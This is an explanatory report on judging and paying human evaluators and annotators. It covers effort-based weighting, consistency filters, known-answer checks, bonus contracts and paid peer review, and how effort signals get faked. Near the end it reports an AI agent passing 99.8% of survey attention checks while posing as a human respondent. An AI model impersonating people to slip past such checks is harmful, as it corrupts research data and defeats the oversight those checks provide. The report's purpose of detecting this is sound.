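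With natural logarithms, a careful annotator gets a weight of 1.73, an expert who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, and a guesser gets zero. One expert therefore outweighs one careful annotator but not two. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

Effort doesn't appear in the formula, so a person's usual pace is useful only when it improves the estimate of *p*. If the organiser already knows how accurate that person is on this kind of item, pace adds no information.

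Suppose 22 of the 100 annotators work unusually fast, and 14 of those 22 are guessers. As a group, the fast annotators get 62.7% right and the other 78 get 82.3%. The formula gives the two groups weights of 0.52 and 1.54, so a fast annotator should count about a third as much as a slower one. A time cut-off that removed all 22 would give them no weight.

The right weight also depends on how accurate the eight fast careful people are. In the last two rows below, they are experts who get 95% right, and the other 72 careful people average slightly under 85%, so the average for all 80 is still 85%.

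| Who works fast | Accuracy of the fast group | Accuracy of everyone else | Right weight for a fast person, if others count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 guessers and 8 ordinary careful people | 62.7% | 82.3% | 0.34 |
| 14 guessers and 8 experts | 66.4% | 81.3% | 0.46 |
| 8 experts, because the guessers have learned to wait | 95% | 76.5% | 2.5 |

The third column also shows the average accuracy after a filter removes all the fast annotators. In the first two cases, the filter raises accuracy above 78%. In the last case, it removes the best annotators and no guessers, so the remaining pool is less accurate than the unfiltered one. An organiser who kept the old weights would make a similar mistake, because the fast annotators now deserve more weight than the others.

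Even in the most favourable case, weighting by pace gains little. Suppose three annotators from a large pool with these proportions judge each item. A simple majority is right 87.6% of the time, and the weighted vote 88.1%. The weights can change the result only when two fast annotators outvote a slower one, and only 11% of items have that mix of annotators.

Deleting the fast judgments without replacing them leaves some items with only one or two votes and lowers accuracy to 86.4%. Replacing every deleted vote with one from a slower annotator raises accuracy to 91.7%, but requires collecting about 28% more judgments.

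Two studies of crowdworkers judging whether public statements were true also found little benefit from weighting. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) weighted workers by signals related to the quality of their work, such as questionnaire answers and scores on a short reasoning test. Agreement with the expert verdicts didn't get worse, but it didn't noticeably improve. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also weighted workers by their reasoning scores and found no significant improvement. These signals measure ability or attitudes more than effort, but they too show that a signal can be related to quality and still change few of the combined answers.

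The formula also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) draws on older research into software failures, which found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. If an item misleads most careful annotators, adding up their weights will make a wrong answer look nearly certain.

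### Extra weight for frequent updaters

The Good Judgment Project used a form of effort weighting when it combined its volunteers' forecasts. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reconstructs the method with the project's data. Each forecast gets a weight equal to

accuracy score × update-frequency score.

The accuracy score comes from the person's record on closed questions, and the frequency score from how many forecasts they have made on the current question. Both run from 0.1 to 1, so frequency alone can make one person count ten times as much as another who is equally accurate. Someone who scores 0.1 on both counts 1% as much as someone who scores 1 on both.

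A tenfold difference in weight is large. In the yes-or-no example, it would be right between a careful annotator and one who was correct only 54% of the time. The comparison is rough because forecasts are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Frequent updaters could also react to later news.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, either in surveys or by trading in a prediction market. Market prices beat a simple average of the survey forecasts. But forecasts from survey teams beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and adjusted the combined probabilities. Scientific American reports that this method's error was 10% to 20% lower than the market's. That gain reflects the whole method, including teamwork, so it doesn't measure the separate contribution of the frequency weight.

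The gain is probably small when past accuracy is available, because update frequency then adds much less information. Atanasov and Himmelstein ran two regressions that included past accuracy, and in one of them update frequency added too little to stay in the model.

Karvetski and colleagues tested how well measures from one tournament season predicted forecasters' accuracy in the next. Past accuracy correlated with later accuracy at 0.70, the number of forecasts per question at 0.52, and the average length of written reasons at 0.30. The researchers scaled accuracy by the share of questions each person answered, which may have favoured measures of activity. For single forecasts, the correlations were only 0.13, 0.09 and 0.03.

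They also tested whether selecting forecasts would improve the crowd's answer. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the top 20 or the top 10 on a given measure, and combined those. The clearest gains came from choosing people with good past accuracy, or people whose explanations usually showed good reasoning. Choosing individual forecasts by the length or content of their explanations did little. The median was also harder to improve on than the mean, because a few bad forecasts hardly move it. An organiser who already combines judgments with an outlier-resistant method therefore has less to gain from filtering them.

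Some projects still use the length of explanations to weight forecasts. The project in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gave more weight to accurate forecasters, to those who made frequent small updates, and to those who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. This might help identify better forecasters, but probably not better individual forecasts.

### Where to put the cut-off

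A filter raises average accuracy whenever the people it removes are less accurate than the people it keeps. This standard is easy to meet, so relying on it can justify filters that are far too strict. Suppose the organiser in the example raises the minimum time until it removes 18 guessers and 30 careful people. Average accuracy among those left rises from 82.3% to 83.7%, but the 26 additional people removed were right 79.6% of the time, and the organiser has lost almost half the workforce.

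The simplest cut-off is a fixed time, such as the ten seconds in Shi and colleagues' annotation study. Test researchers often set the cut-off at a fraction of the average time spent on each item, which allows for differences in length. An organiser could also base it on how long a very fast reader would need for the text, although an annotator may not need to read all of it if one answer is plainly wrong.

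Setting the cut-off by accuracy is safer. The organiser gives annotators some items with known answers, groups the responses by time taken and finds the time below which people do no better than chance. Under the formula, responses faster than that deserve no weight. Slightly slower ones may deserve some, even if many of them are careless. The organiser has to repeat this for each kind of task, and again if annotators change how they work.

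Ghafouri and colleagues recommend monitoring completion times and flagging unusually fast annotations for review. Flagging takes more work than deletion because someone has to check the annotations, but the reviewer may notice that a fast annotator is an expert.

Filters based on logged behaviour, such as the task fingerprints that Rzeszotarski and Kittur built, can use more information than time alone. Once trained on work of known quality, they need neither an answer key nor several judgments of the same item. However, in the noun-labeling task, 15 of 200 submissions came from browsers that sent no activity data. A filter that treated an empty log as idleness would have rejected those workers because of their software.

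### Inconsistent annotators and unusual views

An organiser can also filter out people whose answers are inconsistent with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

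Inconsistency in this analysis refers to variation in a person's ratings of different requests on the same theme, not to different answers to the same question. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

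To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took the majority, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half, according to the paper's appendix.

Those counts are hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Seventeen requests would be 18.6% of only about 91, while the two counts together, 28, would be 18.6% of about 150, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. If there were about 150 requests, removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed about 11% of the verdicts. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, especially for requests with ratings close to 50, so a random split would be a useful comparison.

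Filtering can also change a verdict without improving it. The more consistent annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore removed many of the more permissive ones. Suppose 48 of 100 people call a request harmful and 52 don't. If a filter removes 50 people, including 35 of those 52, the verdict becomes 33 to 17 in favour of "harmful", even if nobody answered carelessly.

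Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that unstable judgments bias the verdicts towards permissiveness. That may be partly right, but their measure can also penalise people for making distinctions. One theme may contain both mild and severe requests, as in their example of two requests about children tormenting a stray cat, one far more graphic than the other. Somebody who rates the milder request 20 and the graphic one 95 will have more varied ratings within the theme than somebody who rates both 95, but may have read more carefully.

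Repeated items provide much better evidence of noise. In another dataset, PRISM, the same people sometimes rated an identical exchange more than once. One annotator rated a greeting and the AI's polite reply three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. That spread probably doesn't reflect an unusual opinion of the exchange. A filter based on repeats would keep someone who gives the same permissive rating twice, because they are at least consistent.

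Inconsistency also varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, so there was no obvious place to put a cut-off. Background, politics and personality explained very little of it. The researchers note that inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. They also say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by these measures produces a better reward model.

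Whether the organiser should remove unusual views depends on the task. If the question is whether a medicine is safe at a certain dose, a permissive minority may be wrong. But if evaluators are judging how cautious an AI should be with adults who ask about risky hobbies, a permissive minority may be part of the public whose preferences the developer wants to learn. A quality-control rule that removed their judgments would exclude one side of a disagreement about values.

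### Checks that test the answers

Other checks look at annotators' answers instead of how they worked. The table compares these checks with the time cut-off in the original example, assuming each person's mistakes are independent. The pass mark is at least 7 of 10 correct for known-answer items and at least 13 of 20 matches for the other two checks.

| Check | Guessers removed (of 20) | Careful people removed (of 80) | Average accuracy of those left |
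|---|---|---|---|
| Time cut-off | 14 | 8 | 82.3% |
| 10 known-answer items | 17 | 4 | 83.5% |
| 20 repeated items | 17 | 9 | 83.7% |
| Agreement with the majority of three others on 20 items | 17 | 6 | 83.8% |

All of these checks do somewhat better than the time cut-off, and they would still work if the guessers learned to wait before answering. They would also rarely exclude fast experts. Someone who is right 95% of the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing the ten known-answer items.

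Of the methods here, known-answer items need the fewest test judgments because they compare people's answers directly with the truth. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) used such items to rank workers and found that a small group of the best could match or beat a larger group that included weaker workers. The trial forecast in DellaVigna and Pope's study worked similarly. But *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) points out that a score from one test can come from atypical items or become outdated. In forecasting, for example, Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.74 between people's accuracy on two random halves of their questions, but only about 0.45 from one season to another.

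Repeating items checks an annotator's consistency without an answer key, but it can't reveal a mistake that somebody makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't remember their answer. In their example, repeating 5% of the work adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. To decide how much variation to accept on a rating scale, they suggest measuring how much attentive people's ratings vary on very clear cases and setting the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average variation.

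Checking agreement with other annotators often requires no extra data, because organisers already collect several judgments of each item. It is also the check most likely to remove people with unusual views. A careful person who always sides with a minority can agree with the majority less often than someone who guesses.

None of these checks suits a reviewer who approves or rejects AI output when nearly all of it is acceptable. If 1% of the outputs contain a fault, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, is perfectly consistent and usually agrees with colleagues. The organiser can learn more by planting faults in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. If one in every 50 outputs had a planted fault, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day would get four tests a day, compared with about two real faults.

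Ghanem recommends tracking this catch rate over time and comparing how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often it is actually wrong. A reviewer who never overrules an AI that makes mistakes isn't reviewing it. Planted faults also give reviewers practice at finding problems they would otherwise rarely see. The paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test these ideas experimentally.

The planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI's own faults that a reviewer misses by the share of planted faults they miss. If a reviewer misses 40% of the real faults and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the planted faults make the oversight look much better than it is. To calculate the ratio, the organiser needs real faults that somebody has already found by other means. Ghanem also advises keeping the test items secret and replacing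 them regularly.

### Using time together with a test

Even so, effort signals cost almost nothing, are available as soon as someone submits a judgment, and don't depend on an answer key. Time is also recorded for every judgment, whereas known-answer items and repeats cover only a sample. Effort signals can help most at the start of a project, before anyone has a track record. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect forecasters' behaviour and closeness to the consensus to be useful for setting weights at that stage.

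However, effort signals are indirect. They can penalise skilled evaluators, they don't distinguish low effort due to carelessness from low effort due to easy items, and people can fake some of them without improving their work. These weaknesses matter less if the organiser uses the signals to decide whom to check rather than whom to remove.

In the example, giving all 100 annotators ten known-answer items would take 1,000 test judgments, while testing only the 22 fast people would take 220. On average, testing the fast people would remove about 12 guessers and almost no careful people, leaving 88 annotators with an average accuracy of 81.7%. Removing everyone fast would give a slightly higher average of 82.3% but leave ten fewer people. If the guessers learned to wait, the fast experts would pass the test and the average would stay at 78%, whereas removing everyone fast would lower it to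 76.5%. The organiser would still need to test some slower people at random to discover that the guessers were now among them.

Time can also help to interpret a borderline test result. A careful person and a guesser are almost equally likely to get seven out of ten right. In the original example, 72 of the 78 slower people are careful, so a slower person with that score has a 93% chance of being careful. For a fast person with the same score, the chance is 39%. But a fast person who gets all ten right has a 99% chance of being careful, so their speed is no longer much reason for doubt.

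## Should evaluators be paid for effort or for accuracy?

Pay affects how evaluators make their judgments, whereas weights and filters apply to judgments already made. Economists treat this as a hidden-effort problem, in which a principal (here, the organiser) wants a job done but can't see how much effort the agent (the evaluator) puts in. Pay therefore has to depend on something visible, such as hours, finished items or correct answers, which gives evaluators a reason to produce more of whatever is rewarded.

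Suppose a company pays annotators $0.30 per item. Judging an item carefully takes a minute and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Guessing after a glance takes 20 seconds and is right 50% of the time. A careful annotator earns $18 an hour and a guesser earns $54, so the company relies on annotators to give up two thirds of what they could earn.

### What each scheme rewards

| Scheme | Pay depends on | What the evaluator gains by doing |
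|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Recorded time | Staying on the job, whether or not they are thinking |
| Pay per item | Finished items | Working fast and avoiding hard items |
| Accuracy bonus | Correct answers on known-answer items | Judging carefully wherever such an item might appear |
| Peer bonus | Agreement with other evaluators beyond what chance would produce | Giving the answer that careful colleagues would give |

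An accuracy bonus rewards only the part of the job that the organiser can check. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. A code reviewer who earns a bonus for each planted bug will learn to look for the kinds of bug that organisers plant, and may spend less time checking whether the program does what the user wanted. The crowdworkers who described images with stock phrases had found a similar gap in the accuracy check.

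A fixed wage with no bonus can therefore be better, even when one part of the job can be measured well. This is a serious argument for hourly pay in open-ended review, where much of a reviewer's value comes from noticing problems that nobody thought to plant. The argument is weaker for an annotator who answers one yes-or-no question per item.

### How large a bonus has to be

In the example, careful judging takes 40 seconds longer than guessing. For someone whose time is worth $18 an hour, that costs $0.20. Suppose the company secretly checks 10% of items and pays a bonus for each correct answer it finds. Careful judging raises the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, but this affects pay only when the company checks the item. The bonus must therefore be at least

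0.20 / (0.1 × 0.4) = $5.

The required bonus rises quickly when checks are rare or when care makes little difference to the result.

| What the company checks | Correct if careful | Correct if guessing | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of items, against known answers | 90% | 50% | $5 |
| 2% of items, against known answers | 90% | 50% | $25 |
| 10% of items, against an expert's choice, when careful people split 60 to 40 | 52% | 50% | $100 |

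The last row uses the earlier example of two answers that people find almost equally good. Being careful barely changes an evaluator's chance of matching the expert, so the company would spend a lot on payments that depend mostly on luck.

Checking fewer items doesn't change the average bonus, but it makes the bonus riskier for the annotator. A careful annotator who judges 100 items gets $45 on average in either of the first two rows. With ten checks at $5 each, the total will usually be between $40 and $50. With two checks at $25 each, the annotator has an 18% chance of getting only $25 and a 1% chance of getting nothing.

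The average of $0.45 per item is also more than the $0.30 this annotator would accept for a minute of careful work. Even with no base pay, the company pays an extra $0.15 because it can't see effort and half of all guesses earn the bonus too. It could avoid this by paying $0.35 per item and deducting $5 for each failed check, which would leave careful annotators with an average of $0.30. But they would still fail one check in ten, and each failure would cancel the pay for more than 14 items.

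The $5 figure also depends on each annotator getting a fixed number of items. If annotators can take as many as they like, and the bonus is their only pay, careful work earns $27 an hour and guessing earns $45. Raising the bonus wouldn't help, because guessers finish three times as many items and are right more than half as often as careful annotators. The company would have to cap the number of items, deduct money for errors or remove people who fail too many checks.

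### Contracts for annotators

Two papers from 2025 work out what such contracts should look like in preference annotation. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues extend their coin-flip model by letting the annotator choose what share of comparisons to judge carefully. Each increase in that share requires at least as much additional effort as the previous one and benefits the company no more than the previous one did. The annotator dislikes risk and will turn down the job if another option is better. The company can't see the share, but Liu and colleagues assume it knows the annotator's preferences well enough to predict how the annotator will respond to any contract. This is a strong assumption, and a real company would have to learn the response by trying different payments.

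If annotators were indifferent to risk, the model would give the same rule as the $5 example, which is to divide the extra cost of care by how much care raises the chance of passing a check. One check would then work as well as a hundred. But annotators dislike risk, so they need extra pay to accept a contract that depends heavily on luck, and more checks reduce the role of luck.

The paper compares two simple contracts. A threshold contract pays a base wage plus a bonus if the annotator passes enough of the *n* checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. The paper measures each contract by how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could see effort directly. With many checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the threshold contract and 1/*n* for the linear one, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve.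 If these rates held for small numbers, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall by about 58% with the threshold contract and 75% with the linear one.

The threshold does worse because annotators adjust their effort to it. When checks become more precise, an annotator can ease off until they are just above the pass mark and still be fairly confident of the bonus, so some risk of missing it remains even with many checks. However, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu et al.) points out that the threshold lets the company hold annotators to a definite standard, which linear pay does not guarantee.

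The golden-questions paper extends the threshold result to a wider range of tests and recommends a few tens of known-answer items, or up to a hundred. With fewer, annotators may learn to recognise them and work carefully only on those. For someone who judges 1,000 comparisons a week, 50 such items would add 5% to the workload.

There is much less empirical evidence than theory on this question. *How Humans Help LLMs* simulates contracts using assumed preferences for both parties, and it uses real preference datasets only to estimate how often annotators and experts would agree. In those simulations, basing pay on repeated items usually worked better than basing it on agreement with an expert, especially where people's preferences were closely divided.

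In the golden-questions paper, ninety annotators on Prolific each picked the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which had known answers. Annotators who got both of those right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For half of the annotators, these two comparisons looked like the others. For the rest, each of the two carried a note that identified it as an attention check and gave the answer to select.

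| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items, if they passed | If they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated good annotators from weaker ones somewhat better. But everyone had the same chance of a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more accurate. Two items are also far fewer than the paper recommends, and someone flipping a coin would get both right a quarter of the time.

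### Paying for agreement with peers

When there are no known answers, an organiser can pay evaluators for agreeing with each other. Simple agreement is a poor basis for pay, because two evaluators who always choose the left-hand option will agree every time. Peer prediction schemes try to reward only agreement that carries information. One such scheme, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, compares how often two evaluators agree on the same item with how often their answers match on different items.

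Suppose every item has two possible answers, each correct for half of the items. Two careful annotators, each 90% accurate, agree on 82% of the items they share, and their answers to different items match 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.32. Two people who always click on the left score zero because their answers match 100% of the time on both shared and different items. Two people who guess also score zero. To cover the $0.20 cost of care, the organiser would have to pay about $0.63 times the score on each item.

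But a careful annotator whose partner guesses also scores zero. Annotators have an incentive to be careful only if they expect others to be careful too, so a whole group could settle into guessing. Like other checks based on agreement, the score also penalises someone who is right when most people are wrong.

Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. One was the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then favours answers that are more common than people predicted. Another took money away from workers who disagreed with their peers. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), these two schemes did best, each adding almost half a correct answer to the control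 group's average of 2.08. Purely social or psychological incentives had no measurable effect. With 14 schemes compared, the top two may have done best partly by luck. Workers may also have improved partly because the schemes made them think about how others would answer, not just because of the money.

### When bonuses improve crowd work

In a 2009 study, Mason and Watts asked people to put shuffled traffic-camera photographs back in order, varying the pay and the difficulty. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that the amount of work people did rose linearly with pay, but their accuracy did not improve. When paid more, people who were already doing badly produced more bad work.

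*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses improve accuracy on some tasks. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone got $0.50. Some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally found just as many, but they cost $1.50 each instead of $0.97.

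The researchers think an unconditional dollar made people more careful because Mechanical Turk lets a requester reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Workers therefore, they argue, treat flat pay as partly dependent on quality, and have more to lose when it is higher. In support of this, among workers offered no bonus, those guaranteed their pay for finding just one mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee.

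The bonus had to be large enough. A bonus of five cents did little, and each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found across the range tested. The pass mark, meaning the share of other workers' findings that a worker had to match to earn the bonus, mattered less. Marks of 25% and 75% gave similar improvements, although the improvement at 25% could be due to chance, and workers with a mark of 100% did not clearly improve. Most of the schemes that Shaw and his co-authors tested may have had so little effect because they added only three cents to a payment of 30 cents. Ho and colleagues describe an older experiment in which students who got a very small bonus for correct answers to IQ questions did worse than students who got none.

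Raising a bonus that is already large may not help either. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of the bonus alone changed neither effort nor quality, but both rose or fell when the bonus changed from one task to the next. Workers seem to judge a payment against the previous one, so an organiser who starts with a generous bonus and later cuts it may get less careful work.

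The type of task made the biggest difference. Ho and colleagues offered a $1 bonus on three other tasks:

| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes per minute | Yes |
| Deciding whether pairs of pictures were identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear effect |
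| Transcribing speech with strong accents | No | No |

In the picture task, workers with a bonus for accuracy did better than even those with a guaranteed $1.50. In the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right, so there was little left to gain. That can't explain the result for speech, where workers without a bonus got only 75% right. A bonus probably won't help someone who can't make out a word because the accent is unfamiliar.

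Ho and colleagues suggest that organisers run a small pilot at a flat rate and plot time against quality before they decide on a bonus. This is a sensible use of time on task because it assesses the task rather than any individual. But four tasks are a small basis for a general rule, and DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study is a possible exception. A larger accuracy bonus didn't seem to help in that study, even though slower online workers tended to forecast better. Time and quality can also be correlated because conscientious people take longer, in which case a bonus may not improve other people's work.

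### Paying referees

Experiments with journal referees have mostly tested payment for finished reports or for speed, not for accuracy. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran a trial with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, at no cost. Offering $100 for meeting the shorter deadline cut it by another eight days. Neither change had much effect on the quality of the reports. A report takes only a few hours to write, so a shorter deadline mainly changes when a referee does the work, whereas cutting a patent examiner's hours leaves less time to search for prior art.

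*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) reports a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, which alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and sending its usual unpaid invitation. According to CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?*, 49.8% of the people offered payment completed a review, compared with 42.2% of the others, and reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors rated 205 of the 333 reviews and found no difference in quality between the two groups. A single rating of a review is noisy, so the trial could easily have missed a small improvement or decline.

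At those rates, 100 paid invitations would cost the journal about $12,450 and bring in between seven and eight more reviews than 100 unpaid invitations. Each additional review would cost over $1,600, because most of the money would go to people who would have reviewed without pay.

The change in speed was much larger at another journal, *Biology Open*. *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*, says that reviews took 4.6 business days when the journal paid $284 per review, compared with 38 days for unpaid reviews, with no loss of quality. These results fit the pattern Boudreau found across experiments on peer review. An organiser can use such payments to get more or faster reviews, but would need a different scheme to reward reviewers for catching errors.

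### Who bears the risk

Each payment scheme also determines who loses money when something goes wrong. With pay per item, evaluators earn less per hour on hard items. At $0.30 per item, an evaluator who spends the three minutes a difficult comparison needs earns $6 an hour for that time, while one who guesses loses nothing.

Organisers usually set the rate from a pilot study, and the result can be far off. Lim and colleagues cite one project that paid 168% more than it would have based on workers' actual average time, and another that paid 16% less than its target minimum hourly wage. With a target of $10 an hour, those errors would mean paying $26.80 and $8.40 an hour. Prolific bases its recommendations on the median completion time, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values. Even so, about half of workers take longer than the median, so they earn less than the target if the rate only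 just meets it at the median.

Hourly pay solves this problem only if both sides trust the record of hours. Some researchers have proposed paying workers for the time they take, and others have built a system that uses workers' own estimates to top up any pay that falls below the minimum wage. Lim and colleagues say that few organisers have adopted such methods, because workers gain by overstating their time. Relying on the organiser's clock may not be fair either. Rzeszotarski and Kittur found large errors in Mechanical Turk's recorded times, and errors of that size would make a big difference to a worker's wages.

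Accuracy pay penalises evaluators for errors in the answer key. Suppose each answer in the key has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an annotator must match all 20 to earn a bonus. An annotator who never makes a mistake would earn it only 36% of the time, but would almost always earn it if the pass mark were 16. On a marketplace where organisers can reject work, a wrong key can also lose workers their base pay and damage the approval rating they need to get other jobs.

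Errors in the answer key are a realistic concern in preference annotation. The golden-questions paper uses a reward model to pick the comparisons with the most certain answers. On most of the datasets it examined, the model's choice matched the human's in over 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons, so nearly a tenth of those answers could still be disputed. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts check the selected items before anyone's pay depends on them. An organiser can also let annotators challenge a failed check, and can review any item that many otherwise accurate people get wrong. If the key is wrong, everyone who lost a bonus over that item should get the money.

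## How can effort signals be gamed?

Much of the evidence on effort signals comes from settings where nobody gained by looking busy. The forecasting tournament paid its volunteers a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to update their forecasts just to look diligent. Once an organiser uses a signal to pay, filter or promote people, those people have a reason to produce the signal without the effort.

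Gaming effort signals is an example of Goodhart's law, which is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

How quickly an effort signal breaks down depends on how much easier it is to fake than to earn. The annotators who get $0.30 per item can judge one carefully in a minute or guess in 20 seconds. If the company starts rejecting judgments made in under 45 seconds, a guesser who waits until the 45 seconds are up earns $24 an hour instead of $54, which is still more than the careful annotator's $18. A guesser who keeps three items open in separate tabs doesn't need to wait. Each item gets 20 seconds of attention but is recorded as taking a full minute, so the guesser still earns $54 an hour.

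Other annotators will spend the extra seconds rereading the guidelines, which is harmless and may help, or just waiting, which wastes their time. The rule most harms experts who judge an item well in 30 seconds, because their pay falls from $36 an hour to $24. If the experts leave and the guessers learn to wait, the minimum time will have made the workforce worse.

### What it costs to fake each signal

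Time spent is very easy to fake, since an evaluator only has to wait. Workers on Mechanical Turk already leave tasks open while they do others, though probably for convenience rather than to fake effort. A timer that runs only while the page is in view would exclude time spent in other tabs, but it would still count time when an evaluator leaves the page open and watches television. The organiser can check for this with items whose answers are known. If slow answers become less accurate once time is used as an effort signal, some of the extra time is probably idle.

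Activity logs are slightly harder to fake, but a simple script can move a mouse or scroll a page. People may also tamper with the logging. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific about drones, and disabled copying and pasting for one group of 51 on Mechanical Turk. Keystroke data was missing for about 14% of that group and for nobody in the other groups, which suggests that some people had altered or switched off the logging script. An organiser can compare the log with the answer, because a long paragraph should leave a record of typing or pasting.

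Revisions are also easy to fake. A forecaster can move from 60% to 61%, and an annotator can switch from answer A to answer B and back. There is no direct evidence of faking in the tournament, but forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others with similar updating habits. Instead of counting revisions, which treats a move from 60% to 61% the same as a move from 60% to 95%, forecasting organisers can score each revision by how much it improved the forecast. If the event happens, the first move cuts the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.152, while the second cuts it to 0.0025.

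Written reasons used to take more effort, because somebody had to write them or find text to copy. Even crude copying misled human raters in the padded-review experiment. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* that useless text misleads automatic length counts in the same way, so they also measure how many separate points a review makes and how often it refers to a particular section, figure or line of the paper. An organiser can check whether the passage a reviewer cites supports the criticism, but this takes much longer than counting words.

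Self-reports are easy to fake. Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used a language model and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific said no, although a few appeared from the logs to have used one. On Mechanical Turk, 39% of the group that could copy and paste said yes. Anonymity may make people more honest, but it prevents an organiser from using the answers to judge individuals.

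### Reasons from a language model

Annotators can use language models to produce long, plausible reasons with almost no effort. An annotator can paste two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and why, and submit the result, so the developer pays for a human preference but receives the model's.

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a text-summarising task. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a model, so the figure may not apply to other work. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey, with the same entry requirements, on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a model. They flagged people who admitted using one or whose copying and pasting suggested it, so they would have missed anyone who retyped a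 model's answer without admitting it.

The suspected users would have passed most checks on effort:

| Signal | Suspected model users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Median time on the survey | 607 seconds | 372 seconds |
| Average mouse clicks | 72 | 69 |
| Median length of an open answer | 31 words | 12 words |
| Correct on a reading question | 67% | 91% |

The differences in time and clicks could be due to chance, but nothing indicates that the suspected users looked lazier. The reading question was simple and had a known answer, which the main chatbots all got right. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a model for the open questions and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, their written reasons were no guide to how carefully they answered the other questions. The marketplace may also explain part of the gap, since 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk.

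Even with copy and paste blocked, at least 27% of respondents may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

### Agents that do the whole task

An AI agent can also take over the entire task, including the clicking. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Researchers designed those checks to catch people who weren't reading, so they rarely catch an agent that processes all of the text.

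That result shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and supplied the detection tool.

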